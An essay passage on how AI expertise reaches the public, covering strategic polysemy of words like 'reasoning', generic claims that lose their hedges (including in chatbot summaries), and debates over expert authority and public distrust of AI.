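The public often hears about a different disagreement from the one experts are having. One cause is that many technical terms are also everyday words. Polysemy is when a word has several related meanings. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call it *strategic* when the speaker benefits from having two meanings available at once. Their term "glosslighting" describes giving a familiar word a narrow technical sense, letting it suggest something grander, and falling back on the narrow sense if anyone objects.

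Their examples include "reasoning". A widely cited paper by Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write intermediate steps first. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Readers who see only the title are likely to take the word in its everyday sense. "Understand" can mislead in the same way. A company might report that its new model is better at "language understanding", meaning that it scored higher on a test, and a customer might conclude that the chatbot understands what people tell it.

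LaCroix and colleagues count the use of a familiar word as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even if the speaker doesn't intend those effects. They therefore don't have to prove anyone's motives, but this also makes the accusation easy to make. Evidence of what audiences infer would strengthen it. The accusation also assumes that the word's everyday meaning doesn't apply to language models, which is often what the experts disagree about. Someone who thinks that language models do reason would say that "reason" is the right word.

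Claims also lose their qualifications. Linguists and psychologists use the term *generic* for a statement about a whole category that lacks a word such as "some" or "many". Two examples are "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" and "LMs understand language". The charts of the 2022 survey used the second as a label in place of a much more careful statement.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees 18 research findings each, six as generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Laypeople judged the generics to be more credible, and to apply to more people, than most of the scientists did. Scientists may therefore leave out a limitation that their colleagues will infer but other readers will miss. The 18 findings came from psychology and medicine,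 so the study is only indirect evidence about how people read claims about AI.

Peters and colleagues also asked two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate the sentences. The chatbots rated the generics even more highly than laypeople did. Earlier research they cite found that language models replaced qualified claims with generics when summarising scientific texts. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Some of them have presumably learned what experts think of language models from AI summaries that left out the experts' caveats.

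### What open dispute does to expert authority

The sociologist Noortje Marres, who worked on the Warwick consultation, and her colleagues argued in 2025 that public controversies about AI can reinforce the authority of experts. Disagreement shows that experts can be wrong, but a staged debate also settles in advance who gets to speak and about what. The audience at the Computer History Museum could vote for Bender or Bubeck, but the museum had already chosen both speakers and the question. A nurse whose hospital was about to introduce a chatbot might have preferred to ask who would check its answers, and might have known more about that than either speaker.

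O'Donovan and colleagues take the contrary view that researchers' diversity of opinion "should be nurtured and made public". In their survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Someone who hears only from company heads and a few famous scientists would not know that researchers are so divided. O'Donovan and colleagues also think their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. Their comparison with the public fits this idea poorly, because the public is furthest from AI research but was much less enchanted than the researchers.

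Marres and O'Donovan could both be right, because one is concerned with who chooses the questions and the other with how many answers people hear. Publishing the full range of researchers' opinions would inform citizens but would still treat researchers as the people whose opinions count.

A French study suggests that some people reject the experts' dispute altogether. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* analyses about 1.15 million comments, posted between March 2022 and May 2024, on the broadcaster TF1's YouTube news videos about AI and other subjects, such as nuclear power and climate change. When the subject was AI, commenters mostly attacked elites and institutions and seldom argued with one another about the technology. People who comment on news videos are not typical of the public, but those who see AI as something that powerful institutions impose on everyone else may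 think a professor and an OpenAI researcher sharing a stage are on the same side.
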